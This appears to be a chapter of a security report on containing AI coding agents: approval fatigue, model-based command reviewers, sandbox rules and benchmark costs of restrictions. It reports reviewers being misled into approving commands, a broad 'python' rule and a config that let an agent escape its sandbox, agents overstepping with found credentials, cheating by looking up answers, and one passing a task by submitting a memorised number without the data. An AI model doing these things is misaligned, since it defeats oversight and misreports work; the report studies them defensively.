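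The decline is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the approval rate is. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue can explain only part of the result. They also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and Anthropic ran the study to support a product decision. Ana would probably do better with her own files, but it is hard to say how much.

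People did better in an experiment with less technical requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, such as payments and messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60 per cent of those seven. The frequent overreach and short day would have kept people alert, but the result suggests that people can catch far more than 13.6 per cent when they understand the consequences of a request.

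If reviewers' attention runs out, asking them to approve commands more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model in which each prompt makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one. The reviewers were simulated, so the result shows that the effect is possible but does not measure its size in people.

A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts. Anthropic saw 84 per cent fewer after adding one to Claude Code. At that rate, a developer who used to get 100 prompts a day would get 16. If the sandbox removes mostly harmless requests, a larger share of those 16 will be for commands the developer should refuse, which gives the developer more reason to read them.

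### Review by a model

A model can review requests without getting tired. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review both use one, but they differ in which calls they review and what the reviewing model reads:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls reviewed | Shell commands, web fetches, outside tools and edits outside the project, unless a rule already allows them | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and tool calls that need approval |
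| Material the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible updates and the output of tools |
| Harmless calls blocked | 0.4 per cent of real calls | 0.9 per cent of requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17 per cent of 52 real cases | 9.7 per cent of synthetic cases |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

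The error rates come from different tests, so they can't show which reviewer is better. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the classifier reads so little. Without the agent's explanations, the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and without the output of tools, instructions planted in a file can't reach it directly. The drawback is that the classifier may not know where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or invented it. (Anthropic has since given it some facts about the project, such as whether a repository is public.)

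The classifier works in two passes. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. In the second, the model reasons about any flagged call, checking it against a list of forbidden categories, then the exceptions, then what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not cover deleting a batch of them.

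In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

Codex's reviewer can look at tool output and run read-only checks to find out what a command would affect. It also reads text that an attacker may have written. Under OpenAI's policy, the reviewer may approve low-risk and medium-risk requests, approves high-risk ones only with enough authorisation from the user, and refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

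*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

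Neither product reviews ordinary edits inside the project, so deferred effects can pass both of them.

Anthropic's study also compared its auto mode classifier with the human testers on the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having a tired person review the commands it allowed would have stopped very few more.

Auto mode performs worse on harder cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises AmPermBench, a benchmark with deliberately ambiguous instructions and permitted targets placed next to forbidden ones. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that overstepped. Some of these actions were of kinds that never reach the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3 per cent among those that should have reached it. These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent,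 which comes from real sessions, but they show how much the miss rate depends on how clearly the user has said what is allowed.

### Harmful commands in 10,000

How many harmful commands get through depends on how many the agent attempts. Let N be the number of commands that reach the classifier and b the harmful share. With a miss rate of 17 per cent, the expected number that pass is 0.17 × b × N. For 10,000 commands:

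| Assumed harmful share | Harmful commands | Pass auto mode | Pass a reviewer who catches 13.6% | Harmless commands auto mode blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 40 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 17 | 86 | 40 |

The shares are assumptions, and the 17 per cent is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In the middle row, the chance that at least one harmful command passes is 84 per cent if misses are independent. Any team that runs agents all day will eventually reach 10,000 commands, so it should plan for some misses.

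Anthropic replies that no model-based defence can stand alone and that the environment should limit what a missed command can do. If a sandbox stopped four in five of the misses, the 17 in the bottom row would fall to about three. Those three would probably include uploads to permitted hosts, which neither layer handles well. This approach also depends on having a sandbox, and Claude Code's is off by default. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is meant to make up for missing controls in the environment, and where those controls are missing, auto mode is the main protection.

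The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that auto mode is now the built-in default on every plan, but that Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It also says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every command carefully.

### Once, for a session or always

An approval also has a duration:

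| Scope | What it covers | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Once | The exact request | Similar prompts pile up and get less attention |
| Session | Actions of the same type until the session ends | The agent changes a script after the user has approved running it |
| Standing rule | Every matching command in every session | The rule outlives its reason, or matches more than the user expected |

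A standing rule can remove the approval prompt, the sandbox, or both. In Codex, an "allow" rule lets the matching command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. OpenAI's published rules allow commands such as `gh pr view`, which shows a pull request. These commands only read information, so the extra rights do little harm.

With other commands, the combination is dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. The agent can write a Python script and run it with the user's full rights, so this one rule undoes the restrictions of workspace-write. One configuration file allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

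OpenAI recommends precise rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests. Even this rule allows much more than it appears to, because the agent can edit the tests. A safer rule would skip the prompt but keep the command in the sandbox. If the command needs more access, the user can add one writable folder or one host. OpenAI also recommends this when too many routine actions need review. Claude Code's auto mode partly addresses the problem by ignoring broad rules for interpreters such as Python, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.

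Rules written in advance can also leave decisions to later prompts. In Yan's experiment, participants in one group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group saw fewer prompts than people who approved every action, 10.9 against 18.0, yet blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked.

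Some agent requests should be blocked, with no option for anyone to approve them. NVIDIA puts changes to an agent's own configuration files in this category, though the user can still edit those files by hand.

### Matching isolation to the user

Anthropic says the choice between approval and isolation should depend on how well the user can judge commands. Claude Code can therefore ask for exceptions to its sandbox, while Claude Cowork relies on a virtual machine. Where exceptions require expertise that the typical user lacks, Anthropic says administrators should set a boundary that is always on and has no exceptions.

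In one experiment, people recruited for a coding study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so being able to read a command is not enough to make approval a reliable safeguard. A team could test its own reviewers by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and counting how many people refuse it. If few do, the team needs tighter isolation, however skilled its developers are.

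Government advice gives people a larger role. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that:

- system designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and never leave that decision to the agent;
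- a person approve any high-impact action before it runs;
- checkpoints cover actions where mistakes are costly, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records;
- requests to delete logs wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed them.

Codex's sandbox broadly fits the first recommendation, because people set the boundary that triggers a request. Auto-review and auto mode don't satisfy the second on their own, since a model may approve a high-impact action that no person sees. To follow the guidance, a team could withhold the credentials for such actions from the agent and have a person carry them out.

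The checkpoint for network connections is harder to apply to a coding agent. Many of the requests that leave Codex's sandbox are mundane network calls, and approving each one would bring back approval fatigue. An egress allowlist is a reasonable substitute because an operator approves the destinations in advance. The agencies also advise sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would let a team prompt only for the few that nobody can undo. They warn that if a system checks access only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that no longer applies. A standing approval rule that everyone has forgotten creates much the same risk.

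## What restrictions cost in completed work

An agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask when a rule blocks a command, so it has to find a permitted way to finish the task, and sometimes there isn't one. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much work agents lose this way with their tool Boundary-Bench.

They ran 12 pairings of a model and a harness on version 2.1 of *Terminal-Bench*, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as recovering lost Git changes, compiling an old program or setting up a mail server. Each task has its own environment, a solution written by a person and tests that check the result. Every pairing attempted every task three times at each of three levels, which makes 9,612 runs:

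- **Open:** the agent is root, the administrator account on Linux. It can write anywhere and contact any host.
- **Ordinary user:** the agent loses root and cannot regain it with `sudo`. The network stays open.
- **Strictest:** the agent can also contact only 205 listed domains and write only in its working, temporary, cache and settings folders. The kernel blocks every way of gaining privileges.

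On the four-step ladder, the strictest level is close to workspace-write with an egress allowlist. Its list of allowed domains adapts the default for Claude Code's cloud sessions. Before each run, probes checked that every limit worked, and runs that failed this check did not count. The agents were not told about the limits, so they encountered them as ordinary errors, such as a refused connection or a read-only file system.

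| Model and harness | Solved, open | Solved, ordinary user | Solved, strictest | Rise in cost, open to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 33.0% |
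| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 46.9% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 34.4% |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167.3% |

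At the strictest level, every pairing solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success, at 7.1 points, but by far the largest rise in cost, at 167.3 per cent. The largest drop in success was 18.3 points, for Claude Sonnet 5, and the smallest rise in cost was 16.0 per cent, for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The cost per solved task, which is the cost of one pass through the tasks divided by the number solved, rose from about $0.61 to $0.89 with GPT-5.6 Sol and from $0.63 to $1.85 with Grok 4.5. Both increases are small compared with the cost of a developer's time, so for most teams the lost tasks will matter more than the model's bill.

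The choice of harness can affect task success more than the access policy does. When Davidovich and colleagues moved GPT-5.6 Luna from Codex to Grok Build, its success rate with unrestricted access fell from 71.9 to 34.5 per cent, about twice the drop that the strictest policy caused in Codex.

### Seven impossible tasks

Seven of the 89 tasks cannot be solved at the strictest level. Six require writing to a protected system folder, for example to install a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh requires a file available only from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, which is not on the list.

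With unrestricted access, agents solved these seven tasks in roughly 88 per cent of attempts, so the seven account for much of the loss in the table. Without them, the drop in success rate ranges from 2.4 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.

The seven tasks that no agent could finish at the strictest level also account for much of Grok 4.5's bill. One pass through them cost about $1.28 with unrestricted access and $47.85 at the strictest level. That increase makes up about 60 per cent of Grok 4.5's extra spending. A spending limit for each task would have avoided much of it, and a plain instruction that system folders are read-only might have too.

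An agent can sometimes pass a task that its restrictions should make impossible. In the Hugging Face task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset. In 13 runs at restricted levels, it passed by submitting the exact expected number. The paper describes one of these runs, in which the agent never obtained the data. The model may have memorised the answer from training material. On a real project, a blocked agent could just as easily submit a plausible but wrong number.

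### How much of the loss came from losing root

The averages for the 82 solvable tasks are the fairest measure. They include corrections to five tests that checked for software only where root could have installed it. At the strictest level, one of these tests failed every agent before it was corrected and passed 80.6 per cent of attempts afterwards.

| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Open | Ordinary user | Strictest |
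|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Losing root access accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points. An agent on a developer's laptop usually starts as an ordinary user without root access, so the relevant comparison for Ana is between the second and third columns, which differ by 1.8 points.

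That difference could be partly due to chance. With 2,952 runs at each level, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 4.2. Four of the 12 pairings solved slightly more tasks at the strictest level than as an ordinary user, while Kimi K3 had the largest drop, at 5.7 points. The change in cost between these two levels was under 3 per cent for half the pairings but reached 45 per cent for Grok 4.5.

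The share of the drop in completed work attributed to removing root also depends on the order of the steps. An ordinary user already can't write to most system folders, so making them read-only after root is removed changes little. If the study had restricted files first and removed root second, losing root would probably have accounted for less of the drop. Davidovich and colleagues also changed the network, file and privilege rules together in the last step, so the 1.8 points can't be attributed to any one of them.

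### Workarounds, timeouts and wrong solutions

Agents rarely gave up when a rule blocked them. At the strictest level, about 59 per cent of the additional failures were runs that timed out, and 37 per cent were runs that finished with a wrong solution. The four models in Terminus-2 accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while the Codex pairings mostly added wrong solutions.

Davidovich and colleagues looked more closely at two tasks, running GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times on each without restrictions and 100 times at the strictest level. The success rate stayed at around 84 per cent when the task was to compile CompCert, a C compiler, but fell from 90 to 29 per cent when it was to train an image classifier with an old toolkit. The median cost roughly tripled on both. After reading all 200 restricted runs, they attributed almost all of the extra cost to workarounds, in which the agent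 gave up on the blocked route and built the tools from source or looked for substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

When a pairing solved the same task at both levels, the restricted run took 13 per cent more time and 26 per cent more tokens on average. A team that adds restrictions should therefore raise its time limits, or it will cut off some workarounds that were about to succeed.

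A workaround can also leave a setup that works only for the agent. One task required a package for R, a statistics language. In 31 of 36 restricted runs, the request to the main R package site was blocked because the site wasn't on the list, and the agents searched until they found the package in a permitted Ubuntu archive. Nearly all of them then computed the right answer. But each agent had specified the package's location only in its own script, so a fresh R session couldn't find it and every run failed. Ana would have the same problem if her agent's tests passed in its session but failed in her terminal.

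### What the denials show

At the strictest level, about a third of the 2,051 runs with complete records contained at least one denied operation. Of the 5,800 denials, 90.5 per cent concerned the network. This share exaggerates the network's importance, because package installers retry automatically. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network denials, while runs that hit a privilege limit averaged 1.4 privilege denials. Network denials still affected the most runs, at 500, compared with 283 for privilege denials and 158 for file denials.

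The restrictions rank differently when compared by how many of the supplied human-written solutions they blocked. At the strictest level, the solutions to 32 of the 82 solvable tasks stopped working. The file and privilege rules blocked 26 of these solutions and the network rules blocked 17, with 11 blocked by both. Many of the 32 installed a tool system-wide with `apt-get`, which needs root.

A defender who sorts a denial log by volume will see mostly retries. Grouping the denials by task and destination is more useful, especially since five tasks produced over half of them. Installing common tools in the agent's environment beforehand would prevent many of the file and privilege failures without expanding the agent's permissions.

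### Predicting the cost from known solutions

Replaying a task's known solution under a policy shows in advance whether the policy will hurt agents' performance on that task. On the 50 tasks whose supplied solution still worked, agents' success rate fell only from 73.8 to 71.8 per cent. On the 32 where the supplied solution failed but another was possible, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent, and the average cost rose to 2.59 times its unrestricted level. These 32 tasks account for 83.5 per cent of the additional failures. The two groups were about equally hard without restrictions, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

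Suppose a team replays its past work. Let a be the share of tasks whose known solution still works, b the share that needs another route and c the share that becomes impossible. Let s be the agent's usual success rate on the impossible ones, in per cent. If the benchmark's losses carry over, the expected drop in success, in percentage points, is

2.0a + 15.8b + sc

Suppose that of 100 past changes, 85 still work, 12 need another route and 3 become impossible, and that s is 80. The expected drop is 6.0 points, with 1.7 from the changes that still work, 1.9 from those that need another route and 2.4 from the impossible ones. The three impossible changes account for more of the drop than the 12 that need another route, so the team should start with them, perhaps by installing one tool or adding one host.

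Ana could do this with changes that her project has already merged:

1. Check out the commit just before the change in a fresh sandbox with the proposed limits.
2. Run the commands that the developer used to install, build and test.
3. Apply the change and run its tests.
4. For each failure, record the rule that caused it and look for a permitted alternative.

Some failures will be trivial. One of the benchmark's supplied solutions broke only because it tried to install text tools it didn't need. The formula's coefficients are rough, since they come from the same tasks that revealed the pattern and nobody has tested them on others yet. The replay needs no model and is worth doing even if the team ignores the formula.

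### Limits of the benchmark

These figures all come from one benchmark, with three attempts per task and one reasoning-effort setting. Many of its tasks involve installing or administering software, and restrictions hinder that work more than they hinder ordinary edits to a project that already builds. The agents also were not told about the limits, though a team could easily tell them. For both reasons, a typical coding agent's loss in completed work could be smaller.

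Other features of the study may have led it to understate how much work restrictions prevent. The list of 205 domains is generous. Davidovich and colleagues showed that two of the tasks could still be solved by downloading copies of Hugging Face files from GitHub and Amazon's cloud storage. A shorter list would probably be safer but prevent more tasks from being completed. The agents could also commit to Git repositories in their working folder, which Codex's sandbox prevents.

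The study did not test a fully offline or read-only agent, so it has no figures for the lower half of the ladder. It also did not measure how much the restrictions improved security. Accomplish AI, which employs the researchers, paid for the runs, though the researchers have released the code so that others can repeat them. The row for Claude Fable 5 combines results from two models, because Anthropic's safety filters passed 29.9 per cent of its requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

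### Agents that cannot run code

In a read-only sandbox, tests and builds often fail, so the agent has to work mostly by reading. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar restriction in *To Run or Not to Run*, using 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a public collection of real GitHub issues. Their agents could always edit files. In one mode they could also run code freely, while in another a prompt told them not to run tests and the project's libraries were missing.

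When Claude Code and Codex couldn't run code, their bug-fix rate was only 1.25 percentage points lower. Across 400 paired attempts, the agent succeeded only with execution in 21 cases and only without it in 16. Without execution, Claude Code used 56 to 62 per cent fewer tokens and took about half the time, while Codex saved much less.

Despite the prompt, Claude Code tried to run tests on 34 of the 200 bugs, so Lin and colleagues repeated 100 of the bugs with rules that blocked test commands. Claude Code fixed 63, compared with 67 when execution was allowed. The difference could be due to chance, but a sample of 100 bugs is too small to rule out a loss several percentage points larger.

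They attribute this to the agents seldom learning much from their tests. Both commercial agents usually found the right file by reading alone, and more than half of their attempts needed a single edit. For most of the bugs they failed to fix in either mode, the attempted fix passed the tests the agent chose to run but failed the official ones.

The SWE-bench results call for caution because the bugs and their fixes have been public for years, and a model may reproduce some fixes from its training data. The researchers repeated the comparison with an open model whose training ended before one of the two bug sets appeared, and execution made almost no difference there either. But that model fixed only about 10 per cent of the bugs, so any loss from restricting execution would be hard to detect.

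Execution appears to matter much more when the model doesn't know the language. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) gave an agent documentation for an unfamiliar programming language. Without the tools to run and submit code, the agent's accuracy fell sharply to 53.55 per cent, barely above that of a simpler system that only looked up passages. A team whose project uses a little-known language or an in-house framework should expect to lose more than 1.25 points.

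Removing an agent's editing tools is less restrictive than removing its ability to run code. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) either took away the editing tools of Claude Code and Codex but left them a shell, or replaced all their tools with one that runs code. Success rates changed by less than three points. An agent with a shell can still write any file its account allows, so removing its editing tools provides little containment, which is the main reason it has little effect on completed work.

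### Agents without a network connection

There is no comparably direct measurement of how the offline step affects task completion. A sound test would run the same coding agent on the same tasks with and without network access, using tasks whose answers are not online. Each published comparison fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

An agent with internet access can cheat on public tasks by looking up the answers. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs from their documentation. In one experiment, they gave four models open internet access but forbade cheating. A panel of judging models flagged cheating in 20 to 36 per cent of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain.

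Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 public tasks with network access and 50 without it. If it copied 20 of the 70 solutions from the internet, network access may not help it with new work, despite the 20-point difference.

*DoGBench* (2026) tested offline agents on updating software documentation and reviewed 683 runs on tasks that no agent had solved. Network requests were blocked in 73 of those runs, but in 63 of the 73 a correct answer didn't need the network. The agents were mostly trying to install dependencies or run formatters. They sought outside information that the task required in only 10 runs, or 1.5 per cent of those reviewed. The review covers writing documentation, not building software. In an earlier pilot with web access, agents retrieved the published answer in 26 of 85 runs, which is a common problem.

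Search can help considerably when a task requires knowledge from outside the project. In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested agents with search tools on 500 harder tasks and blocked access to the original solutions. The average score for GPT-5.4 in Codex rose from 48.48 to 56.65 when the prompt encouraged it to search. The gain was 19.4 points on bugs in scientific software and 0.1 on building a project from a written specification. The two runs differed in their prompts, not in the shell's network access, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of going offline. Codex's separate web search would also preserve some of this benefit if the shell were offline.

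Outside coding, *OpenProblemBench* (2026) compared one model with and without web access on 82 open problems in theoretical science. A judging model rated five problems as solved in each condition, but it rated 68 as showing substantial partial progress with web access and 59 without.

On this evidence, an agent may complete nearly as much work offline if the project's dependencies are already installed. That is a plausible guess, and a team would do better to test it by replaying its own past work with the network off.

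### Costs outside the benchmark

Someone has to prepare the environment a restricted agent works in. *SWE-Compass* (2025) fixed the version of every compiler and build tool and filled package caches in advance for Python, JavaScript, Rust, Java and Go so that it could test coding agents strictly offline across many languages. A team that does the same has to refresh the cache whenever the project adds a dependency. Lin and colleagues describe a similar burden for any agent that runs tests, because it needs a working container image for each project and release.

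Winninger's set-up for a personal computer shows how much there is to maintain. It has three tables of firewall rules and caps on memory and processes, in addition to the virtual machine and the proxies. At the end of each day, the user fetches the agent's commits by hand and merges them. This takes little effort for one person with one agent, but a team with dozens of agents would want to automate it without losing the review.

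Boundary-Bench doesn't measure time spent waiting for approval either, because its agents ran with nobody to ask. Suppose Ana takes ten minutes on average to notice and answer a prompt. If the agent sends 100 prompts, it would spend almost 17 hours idle. If a sandbox cut the number of prompts to 16, as Anthropic's figures suggest, the wait would fall to 2 hours and 40 minutes. A sandboxed agent could therefore finish more work in a day than an agent that asks about everything, even if its success rate is a few percentage points lower.

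People also avoid the wait by approving actions automatically. Anthropic reports that experienced Claude Code users do this about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They use some of the time saved on prompts to watch the agent. Restrictions are more useful to these users than success rates alone would indicate, because they limit the damage the agent can do when the user looks away.

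Security teams lose time as well. Where a virtual machine prevents live monitoring, they have to work out what happened from logs, which may have gaps. Even Davidovich and colleagues, who set up their own recording for this purpose, had complete evidence for only 6,194 of their 9,612 runs, because long sessions exceeded the storage limit. An incomplete record can be enough to confirm that an agent hit a boundary, but not to rule it out. A company that needs to rule it out has to pay for more storage and for someone to read the logs.
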